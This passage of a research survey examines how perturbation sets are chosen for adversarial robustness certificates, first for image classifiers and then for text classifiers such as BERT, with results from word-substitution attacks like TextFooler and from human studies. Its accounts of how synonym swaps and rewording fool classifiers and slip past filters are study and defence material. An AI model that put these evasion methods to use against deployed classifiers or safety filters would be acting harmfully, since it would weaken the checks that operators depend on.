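The two models with the best scores under attack never agreed with people about the label-changing images. The last column is based on few images, because the program made only 100 at each radius and many kept their labels. But the pattern held when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models at radii from 0 to 0.4. Models made more invariance errors as the training radius increased, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 made more than an undefended network.

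The protection from training ended almost exactly at the edge of the ball, but the excess invariance extended beyond it. A model trained at radius 0.3 scored 92% under attack at that radius but only 7% at 0.4. A model trained at 0.2 was worse than an undefended one on label-changing images at 0.3 and 0.4.

Ordinary test scores don't reveal this because MNIST digits are centred and straightened, which lets crude features predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives noise of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. The paper gives a simple mathematical example in which the true label is the sign of a feature that equals +1/2 or −1/2. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, has the same sign in nearly all the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate, and no change smaller than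 1 can alter its prediction. But a change just above 1/2 can reverse the true label while the prediction stays the same.

Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the crude features less reliable. Models trained this way agreed with people more often, though at large radii they still did worse than the undefended network.

### A small ball as a necessary condition

One could answer that a radius of 0.4 was a bad choice. A model that changes its answer after an invisible change is not robust, so withstanding changes within a small ball is necessary for robustness, though not sufficient. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defends the ball this way and adds that it let researchers compare methods numerically. This defense accepts that the ball is too narrow and relies on a small radius to keep it from being too broad.

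How small the radius must be depends on the norm and the image. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over the goldfinch in a photograph and found that random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. A model whose label stays the same under every change of that size therefore gives the pineapple the goldfinch's label. The same problem arises with any small object, because covering it changes few pixels.

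For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual max-norm radius is 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model that kept 73.71% accuracy under attack at that radius, a record at the time. They judged that 727 of the 2,629 attacked images it got wrong no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of the 727, most human judges made the same wrong guess as the model. In the others, the labelled object had become hard to make out.

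If people correctly classify every image the model got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is about 90%. The paper's extrapolation from many training runs levels off at about the same accuracy, so more computing power alone would not bring the score to 100%. Removing the 727 images raises the model's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4, so the exact share of invalid images is uncertain. Attacks on robust models also tend to produce images that resemble another class, which makes invalid images more likely than in attacks on ordinary models. Still, invalid images occur at a radius that most of the field had treated as safe.

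A change of 8/255 is not clearly invisible either. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked people to spot altered images and found that they did poorly at small radii but easily noticed changes of 8/255. So the argument from necessity is sound for radii near 1/255, the value in the original storage argument, and gets weaker as the radius grows.

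Progress on the necessary condition has also been slow. Rando and colleagues describe robustness in norm balls as largely unsolved in 2026, after more than a decade of work. Models that do fairly well inside the ball can still classify images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) built images for each of the six pairs of robust models it tested, so that the two models gave sharply different answers. A model that shared people's categories would have matched their answers whenever it disagreed with another model. People largely agreed with one another about the images, but individual models mostly matched them no better than chance.

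*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by making large, obvious changes to an image that leave the model's answer unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the attacked model kept the original label for every image at nearly full confidence, even as the pictures became coloured noise. A second network, not used in the attack, recognised only 48.5% of them, and a pilot with five people also found a large gap between the model and human viewers. Adversarial training did not help. These results are further evidence that robustness inside a small ball reveals little about when a model should change its answer, although the failures are not quite invariance errors, because the oracle gives an unrecognisable image no label.

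### Training towards the oracle

Another answer is to keep a large ball but stop treating all the images in it alike. At a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, an altered image of a frog may still look like a frog, or it may look partly like a deer. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to label both "frog". *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports that doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one method's accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%.

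Their alternative handles the two kinds of image separately. In some training steps, the attack must fool the model while keeping the image visually similar to the original, and the model learns to keep its answer. In others, the attack has no such restriction, and the model learns a blend of its answers to the original and to a strongly altered version, so it may partly follow the change from frog to deer. With their largest network, accuracy at 16/255 rose from 30.87% to 35.31% against attacks that usually leave the label unchanged, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 85%.

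To decide which changes preserve the label, the method measures visual similarity with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal responses to two images, and uses the model's own predictions in place of the oracle's. The usual version of LPIPS failed to separate label-preserving from label-changing images, so Addepalli and colleagues computed it from an averaged copy of the model they were training. This is acceptable in training, where somewhat unreliable judgments can still improve the average result, but it could not support a certificate, because the model would help define its own perturbation set. The paper concedes that the lemma about aligned distances also applies to perceptual distances.

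Learned distances track people's judgments on average. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used LPIPS to limit the attacker and found, from about 14,000 human judgments of image pairs, that LPIPS distance correlated well with how visible a change was to people. But an attacker can also target the distance itself. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested learned metrics on which of two images is more like a third. Changes that people could not see often reversed the metrics' answers, while people's answers stayed the same. Replacing the ball with a learned distance therefore gives a better-fitting set, but the distance is a second model that must be defended.

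### Certificates for rotation and viewpoint

The third answer has come furthest as a matter of proof. Instead of all images within some distance, the set contains every image that a known transformation can produce, such as

S(x) = {x rotated by θ : −5° ≤ θ ≤ 5°}.

A rotation of a few degrees can change many pixels by a large amount, which puts the rotated image outside a small norm ball. But the attacker controls only one number, the angle θ, and each pixel's value follows a curve as θ varies. Given a limit on the curve's slope, the verifier can check a few angles and compute bounds on the pixel's value at every angle between them. It then propagates these bounds through the network as it would for any other input set.

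*Certified geometric robustness* (2026), by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, certifies networks against rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, with tighter and faster results than earlier tools. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers several transformations acting on several objects in the same view, for systems that steer by camera. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends the approach to changes in the camera's viewpoint, where some earlier certificates needed a three-dimensional map of the scene.

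Unlike most norm balls, these certificates cover changes that really happen to cameras. A person still has to decide which changes preserve the label when choosing the transformation and its range. Rotating a 6 by five degrees is safe, but rotating it by 180 degrees makes it a 9. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls label preservation a "subtle underlying assumption" of the norm-ball approach and openly makes the same assumption for its own models of natural variation, such as weather, contrast or background colour. The assumption is easier to check for these models because someone who knows what the classifier is for can decide once that fog doesn't turn a car into a lorry, and the decision holds for nearly all pictures of cars. However, each certificate covers only the chosen transformation, so a certificate for rotation guarantees nothing about fog or a line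 drawn across the picture.

### What text lacks

If nobody can see a difference between two images x and x′, nobody can give them different labels by looking, so O(x′) = O(x) whatever the task and whatever the value of O(x). A sufficiently small ball therefore has a validity of 1, and no judge has to examine its contents. This resolves one side of the dilemma for images, because everyone can agree that the set isn't too broad, even though it is too narrow.

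Text has no such region. The smallest change to the wording is one character or one word, and a reader can see it. Whether it matters depends on what the text says. A one-letter change from "now" to "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete rewrite may preserve its meaning. Shrinking the radius doesn't help, because there is nothing between one edit and zero, and zero is the only safe radius for the tablet instructions.

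Some changes to a text file are invisible, such as replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. They alter the encoding but not the wording. A certificate covering only these changes would resemble an image certificate covering only pixel changes below 1/255. It would be valid and useful, but it would not cover paraphrases.

Embeddings only partly restore the missing geometry. A verifier can draw a ball of any size around a word's vector, but most points in that ball are not words. People cannot read those points, so they cannot say whether the points look the same as the original.

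Image transformations are also hard to imitate in text. A rotation moves the pixels of every picture by the same formula. Replacing "race" with "competition" spoiled the sentence about human kind but would be harmless in a report on athletics, so a substitution rule for text has to take the surrounding sentence into account. Rules that ignore the sentence, such as expanding "don't" to "do not", cover only a small share of the changes a writer can make.

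The region of invisible changes is more useful for research than for security. Gilmer and colleagues found that real attackers seldom need to hide their changes, so a certificate limited to invisible ones would stop few of them. But the region gave image researchers a problem with undisputed answers. They could start with tiny changes and increase the radius until people began to relabel the pictures, and even then they took years to notice that they had gone too far. Rando and colleagues find no comparable bound for large language models, where researchers almost always let attackers write anything. Researchers have since measured the same trade-off between the two kinds of error for text classifiers, but there the dispute over labels starts at the first changed word.

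## Perturbation sets that are too narrow

Text has no set of changes that readers can't see, so anyone who certifies a text classifier has to specify which changes the certificate covers. Most researchers have chosen swaps of individual words, at least as much because a verifier can compute over them as because attackers use them.

### Eight neighbours per word

Jia and colleagues set the pattern in 2019. They gave each position i of a text x its own list of permitted words, S(x, i), which includes the original word. The perturbation set contains every text that takes one word from each list:

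S(x) = {x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i}.

They adapted the lists from an attack program that Alzantot and colleagues had published the year before. A word's list starts with its eight nearest neighbours in an embedding that keeps antonyms far apart. Neighbours beyond a fixed distance are removed, as are words that a language model finds would make the sentence much less probable. In the earlier work, people judged that texts altered in this way kept their original labels. The lists can be very short, and nearly half of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary have no neighbour close enough to qualify.

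A choice at one position does not restrict the choice at any other, and this independence is what makes verification affordable. Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a score g and adds up the scores. The lowest total that any variant can reach is then the sum of the lowest scores at each position:

min over x′ in S(x) of Σᵢ g(x′ᵢ) = Σᵢ min over w in S(x, i) of g(w).

A 33-word text with nine options for each word has about 3 × 10^31 variants, but computing the right-hand side requires only 33 × 9 = 297 scores. If the choice of one word restricted the choice of another, the two sides could differ, and finding the true minimum might require searching the combinations.

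A neural network does more than add up scores, so Jia and colleagues bound its output layer by layer, a method known as interval bound propagation. Each word enters the network as a vector. At each position, the verifier draws a box around the vectors of all the permitted words, running from their lowest value to their highest in each coordinate.

Suppose three words have the made-up vectors (1.0, 0.2) for "good", (0.8, 0.6) for "fine" and (1.4, 0.1) for "great". Their box runs from 0.8 to 1.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the second. If the network computes twice the first coordinate plus the second, and a result above 2 means "positive", the three words give 2.2, 2.2 and 2.9, so all are positive. But results across the box range from 1.7 to 3.4, and the proof fails because the lowest result is at the corner (0.8, 0.1), where there is no word.

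The verifier repeats this step through the network. If a layer multiplies two numbers, the smallest and largest possible products each occur at one of the four combinations of end points. In an attention layer, which gives each word a share of the network's attention, a word's share is largest when its own score is at the top of its range and all the others are at the bottom. Each step can add slack, as in the example.

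Training can make the bounds much tighter. Jia and colleagues trained their networks to minimise a mixture of the ordinary error and the worst error the bounds allowed. The networks also learned to rearrange the word vectors so that the boxes fit the permitted words more tightly. Without this rearrangement, they could not get a convolutional network, which reads a text through a short sliding window, above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

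With this training method, the convolutional network provably classified every variant correctly for 74.2% of the film reviews in a test sample of 1,000. A program that searched for damaging variants reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so the proof understated the network's true accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. With ordinary training, the same network was provably right about every variant for only 0.1% of the reviews, and the search reduced its accuracy to 7.9%. Proving the results for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours. The training method also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

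### Lists that depend only on the original text

Alzantot's program substitutes one word at a time, and after each substitution it looks up neighbours and language-model scores again for the current text. Changing one word can therefore permit or forbid a change to another, and the same word can change several times. Jia and colleagues objected that this produces a "hard-to-define attack surface". Checking whether a text belongs to it would require finding a sequence of permitted steps that leads to that text. Jia's group instead fixed the lists of allowed substitutes relative to the original text, so that checking takes one look-up per word.

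Fixed lists also prevent a word from drifting away from its original meaning. A program that can replace a replacement could go from "film" to "picture" to "photograph", with each word close in meaning to the one before it. The change therefore improved validity and also made the set easier to verify.

Independent lists of substitutes for each word can't express changes that only work together. "I fell asleep" and "I dozed off" mean much the same, but lists that allow both also allow "I fell off" and "I dozed asleep", because each word can change alone. The person writing the lists has to leave out a good paraphrase or let in two bad sentences. A rule that permitted the two changes only together would solve this, but a verifier that draws a separate box for each position would still cover all four combinations.

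### What 10^31 variants leave out

One film review in these experiments has 10^271 variants, and 33 words with full lists are enough to reach the median of 10^31. These numbers are large because independent choices multiply quickly, and they don't measure how much of M(x) the set covers.

All 10^31 variants keep the original's word count and word order, so they exclude paraphrases such as "Once was enough" for "I would not watch it again". *NLP Verification* gives an example with more at stake. Some proposed laws would require a chatbot to admit that it isn't human when a user asks, and users can phrase the question in many ways. Substitutions can't turn "Are you a Robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?", which has more words. They could turn it into "Aren't you a chatbot?" only if the list for "Are" contained "Aren't", which isn't really a synonym.

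Coverage also shrinks as texts get longer. Suppose a review has ten sentences that a writer can reword independently, and the set contains half of the good rewordings of each sentence. It covers (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, of the good rewordings of the whole review. Even at 90% per sentence, it covers only about 35%. The model may handle the omitted texts well, so these shares don't measure the attacker's chances of success. But an attacker needs only one omitted text that the model gets wrong, and the certificate provides no evidence about texts outside the set.

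Jia and colleagues called robustness within a known set of perturbations necessary but not sufficient for a model that understands language, and hoped later work would address a "harder-to-characterize space of possible attacks".

### Later sets

Later work mostly improved the proofs and changed the perturbation sets little. *NLP Verification* lists 16 certification methods published between 2019 and 2023. Twelve define their sets by edits to words or characters, and four by a ball around each word's vector. None certifies a classifier against reworded sentences.

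Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, still use eight neighbours per word, chosen independently, in a text of fixed length. Their contribution is a different bound. If δ is the difference between the vectors of the original and altered texts, the change in any output F of the network is at most

Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|,

where M limits how steeply the output can change with each coordinate and T limits how quickly that steepness can itself change. Training keeps both small. On a collection of questions sorted by topic, a convolutional network trained in this way kept 90.7% accuracy under one attack. The paper calls this certified robust accuracy, but it comes from running an attack program and not from a proof for each text. It also counts only questions that the network had answered correctly before the attack. Those were 63.3% of the total, down from 72.6% with ordinary training,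 so the network withstood the attack on about 57% of all questions.

Even an attacker who only substitutes words may use some that the defender's list lacks. Bouri and colleagues tested three attacks, which take their substitutes from a synonym dictionary, an embedding, and a database that breaks words into units of meaning. They point out that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's list, which is often unrealistic.

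*CluCERT* drops the lists and instead limits the number of changed words. Its guarantee allows any word in the changed positions, but the text must keep its length. "Take 2 tablets a day" has five words and "Take two tablets daily" has four, so no radius around the first text includes the second. The average certified radius for a ChatGPT model was 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. These radii apply to a shortened text, because a language model first reduces the input to a fixed number of its most informative words. An attacker edits the full text, where one change might alter which words the language model keeps, so a radius of three words in the shortened text may not be three in the original.

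*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong et al., 2023) covers more kinds of edit than any of these. It represents a text with two tables, one showing which words the text contains and the other showing their positions. Substitution changes the first table, reordering changes the second, and insertion and deletion change both. Like *CERT-ED*, it takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the text, but it uses noise suited to each kind of edit and gives each kind its own radius.

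The radii are hard to compare because they use different units. For deletion, a radius of two means two missing words. For reordering, the radius limits the total number of places the words move. A radius of 100 covers swapping two neighbouring seven-word sentences, since 14 words each move seven places for a total of 98, but it does not cover swapping two eight-word sentences, which needs 128. For insertion, the radius is a distance between vectors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 2 with BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, covers about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five closest words and 11% of those drawn from the fifty closest.

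| Certificate | Changes inside the set | Limit | Examples of what it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | swaps for listed neighbours, at any number of positions | eight neighbours per word | new word order, any change in length |
| Bouri and colleagues | the same | eight neighbours per word | the same |
| *CluCERT* | any new word at a changed position | on average one to four words, depending on the task | any change in length, heavier rewording |
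| Zhang and colleagues | substitution, reordering, insertion, deletion | a separate radius for each | rewording beyond those radii |

Insertions and deletions together can turn any text into any other, so if a perturbation set allows both, only its radius keeps paraphrases out. Increasing the radius doesn't help much. Getting from "Are you a robot?" to "Am I speaking with a person?" takes five word edits, because the two questions share only the word "a". A radius of five would include this paraphrase, but it would also include every text of five words or fewer, such as "Is it raining?" and "You are a robot".

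### Why the sets stop short of paraphrase

Zhang and colleagues set aside attacks that rewrite whole sentences because rewriting makes it hard to preserve the meaning, and Bouri and colleagues give the same reason. This is a fair complaint about the programs that generated paraphrases for such attacks, but a weaker reason for leaving paraphrases out of the threat model, because a person who wants to get past a filter can reword a message without losing the meaning. Admitting only the paraphrases that preserve meaning would require a judge of meaning, as premise 3 of the dilemma implies, while changed words can be counted without one.

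A model may still do well on texts outside its certified set. Zhang and colleagues ran a relevant test, although its texts are not full paraphrases. They attacked undefended classifiers of news, product reviews and film reviews, collected altered texts that had fooled them, and gave 500 texts from each attack to several defended classifiers. One defence was the method of Ye and colleagues, which certifies only substitutions, so the other attacks fell outside its certified set.

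| How the attack altered the texts | Accuracy of Ye and colleagues' method | Accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| substituted synonyms | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| reordered words | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| inserted synonyms | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| inserted words that a language model predicted | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| deleted words | 66.8% | 77.1% |

The first figure for Ye and colleagues' method counts only correct answers that came with a certificate, while the four below it count all correct answers. The drop outside the certified set, between 6.5 and 19.7 percentage points, is therefore if anything an underestimate. The undefended classifiers had got all of these texts wrong, so some robustness did carry over. CISS, a second defence that certifies only substitutions, did worse overall but showed no clear drop, scoring 57.5% on substitutions and between 54.3% and 65.5% on the other attacks.

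These figures may be too favourable to the defences, because the attacks targeted other classifiers, and an attacker who could query the defended model would probably find more errors. They may also be too harsh, because some altered texts may have lost the meaning that made the original label correct, and a text with many deleted words may have no clear label. When Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether the altered texts were similar in meaning to the originals, it answered yes for 73% on average. Each attack also made only one kind of change, whereas someone rewording a sentence usually makes several at once.

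### Regions of embedding space

Another approach certifies a region of sentence vectors instead of a list of edits. A sentence encoder E turns each sentence into a vector, ideally placing sentences with similar meanings close together, and a small classifier N assigns a label to the vector. If a verifier proves that N gives the same label everywhere in a region around E(x), the certificate covers every sentence that E places in that region, however different the wording.

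*NLP Verification*, by Casadio and colleagues, judges such certificates by two measures. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the proof succeeds. Generalisability is how well the verified regions capture other sentences of the same kind, which the researchers measure by having programs reword the original sentences. The second measure is necessary because a proof about a region that contains only the original sentence is correct but useless.

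For balls, the two measures conflict. A small ball is easy to verify but captures few new sentences, so a high verification rate can be a sign that the regions are tiny. A larger ball captures more sentences but is more likely to include points that N labels differently, which makes the proof fail. Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments and believe they were the first to report it for text.

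They did better by adding typos to a sentence, changing its words, having language models rephrase it, and drawing a region around the resulting vectors. The tightest region without dents, the convex hull, takes too much computation in so many dimensions, so they used a box and rotated it to fit more closely. Even a good box contains much more than the examples. The convex hull of two points is the line segment between them, while a box with sides parallel to the axes usually extends in every dimension. Still, these regions were more verifiable and more generalisable than balls. The researchers attribute the improvement partly to the regions' size and partly to their shape.

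Knowledge about meaning can therefore improve both measures at once, but how much it helps depends on the quality of the rewordings. Vicuna, one of the language models that supplied them, rephrased "How long will I be contagious?" as "How many years will I be contagious?". Both are medical questions, so the change does no harm if the task is to recognise such questions, but it would matter to a system that answered them. The researchers also stopped their program from negating sentences in the medical data, because "no pain when straightening knee" might not belong under the same label as "pain when straightening knee". They kept negation for questions about whether a chatbot is a robot, since asking whether it is *not* a chatbot calls for the same disclosure.

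The encoder can also make mistakes. Casadio and colleagues imagine a verifier certifying that N treats every sentence in a region around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as a question about the chatbot's identity. Vicuna rephrased that sentence as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not such a question. If E places the rephrasing inside the region, N is guaranteed to misclassify it. The paper calls this an embedding error. The region would then be too broad, and it could also be too narrow if it left out "Aren't you a chatbot?"

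These faults are harder to find than gaps in a list of synonyms. A reader can inspect eight neighbours of "good" and object to one of them. With a region, anyone can compute the vector of a given sentence and check whether it lies inside, but nobody can run the encoder backwards to list all the sentences that do. A reader therefore can't object to a particular sentence until someone thinks of it.

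### A specification problem

A successful proof over the wrong set doesn't prompt engineers to look for a problem, whereas a failed proof prompts them to look for a better network or a tighter bound. Kekatos and colleagues, who list what each kind of formal guarantee depends on, note that a certificate that a property holds for every x in S depends on S being the set an adversary uses. They describe the typical failure as a wrongly specified set, not an unsound proof.

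They call the worst gap, attacks that put unaltered material into a false context, "a specification problem before it is a verification problem". No set of altered versions can include these attacks. For paraphrase, the set of meaning-preserving rewordings at least exists, even if nobody can write it down. But paraphrase also needs a specification first, because a better verifier can't prove a more useful guarantee until someone has stated which rewordings count.

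Researchers have few incentives to do that work first. Kekatos and colleagues examined the standard benchmarks for automated fact-checking and found that none includes perturbation sets, so a system can't score higher on them for being robust over the right set. Certified accuracy can even favor the wrong set, because removing texts from S(x) can raise a given model's certified accuracy but never lower it.

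As a first step, they propose a model of the attacker that covers a claim together with its evidence and context. The attacker could paraphrase to a limited extent, cut a quotation short, move a statement to another time or attach a statistic to a different population. Researchers would then have to determine whether the model has a tractable over-approximation, meaning a larger set that contains every attack in the model and that a verifier can handle. This larger set could also contain texts with a different correct answer.

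## Perturbation sets that are too broad

A large perturbation set built from lists of near-synonyms can be too broad, even if the lists are good and no single swap changes the meaning by much. Small changes add up when one word goes through several swaps in a row or when many words of a text change at once.

### Chains of neighbours

Jia and colleagues considered a shortcut that would have made their verifier unnecessary. If a model represents "film" and "movie" by the same vector, swapping them doesn't change its input, so its output can't change either. Protecting against every listed swap this way means giving every pair of neighbours the same vector. But if "film" shares a vector with "picture", and "picture" shares one with "photograph", then "film" and "photograph" share it too. The vocabulary therefore splits into classes, with two words in the same class whenever a chain of neighbours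 connects them.

If each word in a chain shares a vector with the next, then all the words share that vector, even though closeness in meaning is not transitive. If neighbours are at most a distance d apart, the words at the two ends of a chain of n steps can be as much as nd apart.

Jia and colleagues grouped their vocabulary of 50,000 words into classes, and 19,122 of the words fell into a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This happened even though they had allowed at most eight neighbours per word, capped the distance, and used an embedding that keeps antonyms apart. These precautions limit each step from a word to its neighbour, but not the number of steps that can link two words in a class. A sentiment classifier that merged these words could not distinguish "an excellent film" from "a terrible film".

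The same rule was also too narrow. Of the 30,878 words outside the giant class, 24,389 (79%) had no neighbours, so the shortcut would not have protected the model against any of their synonyms. Only about 13% of the vocabulary was in classes of intermediate size. A looser cap on distance would give more of the isolated words neighbours, but could only enlarge the giant class. A tighter cap could break up that class, but would isolate more words.

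The certificate that Jia's group built uses fixed substitution lists, which rule out such chains within one text's perturbation set. The chains return if every text must be certified. Suppose the lists depend only on the word being replaced. A certificate for one text then guarantees that the model gives the same label after one swap, a certificate for the resulting text extends this to a second swap, and so on until "excellent" has become "terrible". Any classifier that labels the two ends differently must therefore fail certification for at least one text in the chain.

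That is acceptable if it fails on texts whose sentiment really is unclear, and there is some evidence that it does. When an attack on the certifiably trained network succeeded, the network had given the correct label more than 70% confidence on the original review in only 14% of cases. For an ordinarily trained network, the figure was 92%.

### Combinations of small changes

Fixed lists still let changes in meaning accumulate across words, since the attacker may change every word in the text once. If each swap independently preserves the meaning with probability v, a text with n swaps keeps its meaning with probability vⁿ.

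In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured v for four attack programs. They ran the programs against versions of BERT trained to classify news and Yelp reviews, then showed crowd workers 100 swaps from each program, each in a short fragment of the text with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that the change preserved the meaning. *TextFooler*, which takes its substitutes from a word embedding, did best, but only 24% of its swaps scored above 5, the value for "somewhat agree". The figure was 13% for a program that uses the synonym dictionary WordNet, and 7% and 3% for two that use a language model to fill in the missing word.

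With v = 0.24, about 6% of texts with two swapped words keep their meaning, as do about 1.4% of texts with three. Hauser and colleagues averaged vⁱ over the number of words i that each attack program changes and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

The estimate assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this overstates how many attacks preserve the meaning, because readers probably become less willing to accept a text as its changes accumulate. But it could also understate the number if acceptable swaps cluster in the same texts. If every swap were acceptable in 24% of texts and none were in the rest, 24% of attacks would preserve the meaning, however many words they changed.

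The result is worse for a certificate because its set includes every combination of swaps, so the set's validity can be low even when the substitute lists are very good. If a text has 33 words and each word has eight substitutes, a randomly chosen member of the set changes about 29 words. If 99% of the listed substitutes preserved the meaning, independently of one another, about 74% of the texts in the set would preserve it. If 95% of the substitutes did, only about 22% of the texts would.

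The synonym lists that attack programs use can mix different senses of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend", and "urge" and "advocate" for the sense of advising a course of action. An attack program that ignores the difference may write "I highly urge it". Of 26,600 swaps that one such program made in news texts, 20.2% matched the sense of the original word and 75.4% used a synonym for another sense.

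Embedding lists did worse by this measure. Chiang and Lee examined the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that *TextFooler* had replaced, using the same kind of embedding as Jia's group. On average, the 30 included 0.22 synonyms for the right sense, 1.01 for a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. About 27 were related to the original in none of these ways. WordNet is a strict standard, since a word it doesn't list as a synonym may still work in a particular sentence, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people about the remaining 27. Jia's lists are also shorter, so they probably contain a higher share of good substitutes.

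### Changed meaning, unchanged label

A classifier's certificate can remain valid when a perturbation changes a text's meaning but not its label, and such perturbations turn out to be common. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine attack programs against sentiment classifiers for film and service reviews. They then had 378 adults each label five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative, without seeing the originals of the altered ones. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for a drop of about 17 percentage points.

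This is far milder than the estimate that at least 96% of attacks are invalid, probably mostly because the studies asked different questions. Hauser's workers judged meaning, and a text failed if even one swap in it failed. Dyrmishi's participants chose between two labels, so they would be right half the time by guessing, and a review usually contains several clues to its sentiment. Later in the questionnaire, they saw altered texts next to the originals and rated whether the meaning had been preserved, from 1 for "no" to 4 for "yes". The average was 2.11, so participants who usually recovered the label mostly thought the meaning had changed.

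| Attack program | Texts that people gave the original label | Average rating for preserved meaning (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| *TextFooler* | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| none (unaltered texts) | 88.8% | |

A review can keep its label even when a word substitution nearly reverses one of its phrases. In a different experiment, reported in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), *TextFooler* changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but readers still gave the whole review the most negative score available.

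Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that texts with more changed words preserved less of the meaning, as the multiplication predicts, but they found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether people gave the original label. For sentiment, then, many small changes in meaning don't necessarily add up to a change of label.

The programs at the top of the table often change labels. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack take their substitutes from a language model, which suggests words that fit the sentence, and "bad" fits nearly every sentence that "good" does. With BAE and CLARE, people did little better than guessing.

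People's accuracy on texts from the last four programs, however, did not differ significantly from their accuracy on unaltered texts. One of the four, FGA, uses the substitutions of Jia's group, which supports the claim that those substitutions usually keep the label but doesn't establish that they always do. Each program had only about 210 ratings and the threshold for significance was 1%, so the test could easily have missed a true drop of five percentage points. FGA also changed at most 20% of the words in a text, while Jia's certificate covers even texts in which every word with a listed substitute has changed.

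### Stricter lists

Allowing fewer swaps narrows the perturbation set, but the attack may then rarely succeed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, people rated on a five-point scale whether altered texts preserved the original meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". *TextFooler* averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack whose lists Jia's group adapted averaged 2.70. The researchers then raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences and added a grammar checker. Ratings for this stricter version of *TextFooler* were close to or above 4 on all three collections of reviews, but its success rate against BERT fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. It fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one collection of film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews.

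Most of the reported successes therefore depended on loose word swaps. When the researchers dropped only the limit on word similarity, the success rate on Yelp reviews rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. They concluded that BERT is fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning. An engineer could similarly conclude that a narrower perturbation set would be more valid and easier to certify.

The stricter thresholds also exclude good swaps. Hauser and colleagues found that more similar swaps were more likely to be acceptable, but crowd workers had accepted many swaps that fell below these thresholds. Removing those swaps increases validity but reduces coverage, and an attacker can still use them.

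The swaps that survive aren't always the best ones either. According to Chiang and Lee, word similarity separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly in an embedding designed for that, but it barely separates synonyms for the right sense from synonyms for the wrong one. It also tends to rank other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", above true synonyms. A high threshold therefore keeps many swaps that preserve the meaning but break the grammar. The grammar checker is supposed to remove these, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each text, it reported only 0.97 errors per text.

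### Successful attacks are a biased sample

All these studies examined texts that attack programs had found, not a random sample of a perturbation set. The programs search for edits that make a classifier change its answer, which a good classifier should do when the label changes, so the search tends to favor edits that change the label.

Suppose a program tries 1,000 altered reviews, 20 of which have really changed sentiment. The classifier correctly changes its answer on 18 of these and wrongly changes it on 50 of the other 980. The program reports all 68 as successes, but 18 of them (26%) are invalid because the review's sentiment really did change, compared with only 2% of the reviews it tried. This distortion grows as the classifier improves. If it had made 10 wrong changes instead of 50, 64% of the reported successes would be invalid.

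Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to fool a film-review classifier by replacing single words while preserving the meaning. They also ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews and had other people rate the sentiment of the results. They then compared the successful attacks with the unsuccessful ones.

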